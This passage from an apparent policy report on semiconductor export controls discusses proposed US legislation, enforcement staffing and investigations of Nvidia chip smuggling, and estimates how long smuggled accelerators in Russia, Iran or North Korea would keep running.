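Congress could tighten that limit. The MATCH Act, another bill in the defense package, would ban all exports to China of immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, according to McGuire. SMIC uses machines of this type to make Huawei's most advanced chips. It would keep the machines it already owns, so the effect would build up over years. Beijing could also retaliate by restricting its own exports, such as rare earths.

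Controls on Nvidia's sales to China also affect Russia indirectly. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same package, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. Like Beijing's block on H200s, this would push Chinese demand toward Huawei and leave fewer Huawei chips for Russian buyers. In the longer run, that demand would give Huawei the money and incentive to expand production, and it might then have chips to spare for Russia.

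Smaller Chinese traders are easier to penalize than Huawei but also easier to replace. Chinese companies that want a license to buy Nvidia's H200s have more to lose. Commerce could make those licenses depend on proof that the buyer hasn't resold accelerators to Russia, Iran or North Korea.

### Enough people to enforce the rules

All these measures depend on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is small for the amount of trade it polices. The Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the bureau in fiscal year 2027. Gerut says this would double the workforce devoted to export controls. The $450 million is only one and a half times Bloomberg's estimate of the cost of Shreya's servers. Congress had earlier approved an extra $44 million for the bureau, along with new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland.

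Investigations also move more slowly than the trade. David Rybicki, the defense lawyer quoted earlier, said most cases take years to develop and that those now under investigation probably won't lead to charges for several years. Main Chain, which imported Shreya's servers, was less than two years old when the last of them arrived. By the time prosecutors charge someone over a shipment, the seller may have closed and the accelerators may be halfway through their working life.

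Agents can stop smuggled shipments when they learn of a scheme early. In a Florida case, prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China through a fake real estate company before agents stopped two more shipments, including one of 50 H200s. The Senate voted unanimously in May 2026 to set up a whistleblower program for chip smuggling, according to *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (Fang, 2026). Tips from whistleblowers could speed up investigations, because a shipping clerk may know within days what an agency would need months to piece together from records.

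Rybicki also said that cases linked to China come first. He expects the bureau to station agents in Turkey and the Emirates, which would also help against Russia and Iran, since the same traders may serve several countries. But new staff who spend most of their time on China won't double the effort against Russia or Iran. The largest recent penalties went to American companies over Chinese business, including $252 million for Applied Materials. Fines are much less of a deterrent to a Hong Kong shell company with no assets to seize.

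### How long delivered machines last

A lack of Nvidia's updates matters little at first for a smuggled server running a finished model, because the software already on the server keeps working and an engineer can get much of the newer software from public websites. Problems start when a new model needs software that no longer supports the chip. Nvidia's CUDA 13, released in 2025, dropped the V100 eight years after the chip's release. If Nvidia supports the H100 for a similar period, the chip would get new software until about 2030, and the old versions would still run after that.

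Breakdowns reduce the stock sooner. Public records don't show how many of Russia's accelerators have failed, but Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s gives a rough upper limit for the annual failure rate. Faults in the accelerators or their memory interrupted that run about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent a year. Many faulty chips work again after a restart, so permanent losses may be closer to 5 percent, though the rate could rise as the machines age.

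If technicians moved working accelerators out of broken servers, Shreya's 1,111 servers would have the capacity of about 860 after five years at a 5 percent annual failure rate, or 690 at 9 percent. That would be enough to run about 170 to 215 copies of Kimi K3, down from 277 at the start. Five to eight years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of how long the servers could run finished models, so those delivered in 2024 would last until 2029 to 2032. This assumes proper cooling and steady power, and both could be a problem in Iran and North Korea.

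Training suffers more from the lack of support. A cluster of a thousand H100s with a 9 percent annual fault rate has a fault about every four days, and each one can stop the whole job until engineers find the bad part and restart from a saved copy. Nvidia's newer cabinets would also be harder to keep running than Shreya's air-cooled servers, because a leak or a broken link can affect many of a cabinet's 72 accelerators at once.

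A small stock of accelerators leaves less room for failures. If North Korea smuggled in only the four servers needed to run one copy of a stolen model, it could expect about three of the 32 accelerators to fail in a year at the higher rate, and the copy might stop at the first failure. One spare server would cost another $260,000 at Shreya's price and provide eight replacements, enough for nearly three years.
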